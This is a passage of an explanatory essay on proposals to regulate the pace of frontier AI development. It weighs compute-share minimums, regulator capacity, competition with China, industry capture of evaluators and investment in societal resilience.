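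Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. In August, members of the AI Futures Project gave median dates for the Automated Coder ranging from 2027 to 2030. If the later dates are right, the measures would start in time. But in their November update, Lifland and colleagues forecast that even the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, the measures would start after AI had taken over AI research, and perhaps after the final stretch had ended.

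### Rivals abroad

The most common objection to all these rules is that they would apply to American companies and help Chinese ones. Amodei gives this as a reason not to stop AI development altogether, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

The AI Futures Project replies that China might adopt similar rules because its leaders also want AI to be safe. If China doesn't, the United States can speed up again when its lead runs low, and will have learned how to run a slowdown in case an international agreement becomes possible. Amodei thinks the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asks Congress for three bills, including one on chip security.

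The replies answer the objection if the slowdown is short. The 60-to-90-day wait would use up a good part of the American lead of four to eight months but probably not all of it, because slower American progress would slow China too. The objection still holds for a slowdown lasting the many years that Lifland thinks necessary, and he agrees that one that long needs China's consent.

Speeding up again would also be harder than it sounds, because the government would have to notice how close China was and lift the limits when the models were most dangerous. However, the chips that companies had kept out of capability research would be available for it immediately.

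### What regulators can know

Amodei's proposal would require an official to decide whether a model's safety had kept up with its capability. That would be difficult because regulators know much less than the companies about what happens inside them. Lifland thinks disputes over such decisions are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. He would still rather give the government the power to make them than leave companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

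A limit on compute requires less of an auditor, who has to count chip-hours and classify jobs. Dean and Larsen's strict definition settles many of the borderline cases in advance. The limit is also harder to abuse. The AI Futures Project points out that it applies to every frontier company alike, whereas officials who judge risk could favour one company or punish another. This worry is realistic because the US government had recently designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

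A simple rule treats good and bad work alike. A company could meet a 25 percent minimum by running huge experiments that produce no useful findings. It would also get no credit for a safer but less efficient design, which a limit on risk would reward. Publication would expose worthless research to ridicule, but the company would still have met its quota. The AI Futures Project accepts much of this criticism. It would eventually prefer limits on risk, but recommends compute shares first because governments could get them working sooner.

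### Companies that write their own rules

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, objects to who is making the proposals. He accepts that Amodei means what he writes, but argues that each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to put off selling shares.

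Karpf's best argument is that the evaluators would not stay independent of the industry. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Evaluators who do the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for jobs there, and if the industry pays them as much as its own staff, they will depend on it. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

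Parts of Amodei's second essay answer him. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz, often a critic of Anthropic, strongly agrees on both points. Neither position obviously benefits a company that operates in every state and could lose a great deal in court. METR also took no payment for its October investigation.

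These answers don't solve the problem with voluntary evaluators. Anthropic could still redact the evidence that METR found most informative, and no law requires it to keep giving evaluators access. Karpf's objection applies less to compute shares, because the detailed schemes come from outside the companies and a percentage is hard to reinterpret once it is in law. But someone still has to pay the auditors, and a government or an industry-wide levy would be a safer source of money than the company being audited.

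### Defences outside the companies

All these proposals concern what happens inside a few companies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the most neglected defence against AI's risks is societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations adapt, which they think will be slow. They want institutional reform.

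If they are right, a month of delay in the laboratory helps less than it seems to, because the main constraint is outside the laboratory. Spending on patching hospital computers or detecting new pathogens would help whether the threat came from a careless company, a foreign company or a stolen model. A safety share inside an American company helps with the last two only if others use its research. Cotra's plan for AI labour also includes defences such as patching and pathogen detection.

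The two approaches compete for money and political attention, but they can be combined. The AI Futures Project's minimum already lets companies donate compute to outside nonprofits, and lawmakers could extend that to public defences. This would make the minimum easier to meet and harder to audit, since companies can claim that almost any useful product makes society more resilient.

Resilience helps least against the danger that the pacing proposals address most directly, which is a company using its own AI to speed up AI research. The company can use a new model to improve the next one on the day it finishes training, without waiting for hospitals, courts or customers to adopt anything. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. People who expect that automation to stall, or to produce systems that still depend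 on slow human institutions, should put more into resilience, while those who expect a single company to go from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI in 18 months have more reason to want rules on how that company uses its chips.
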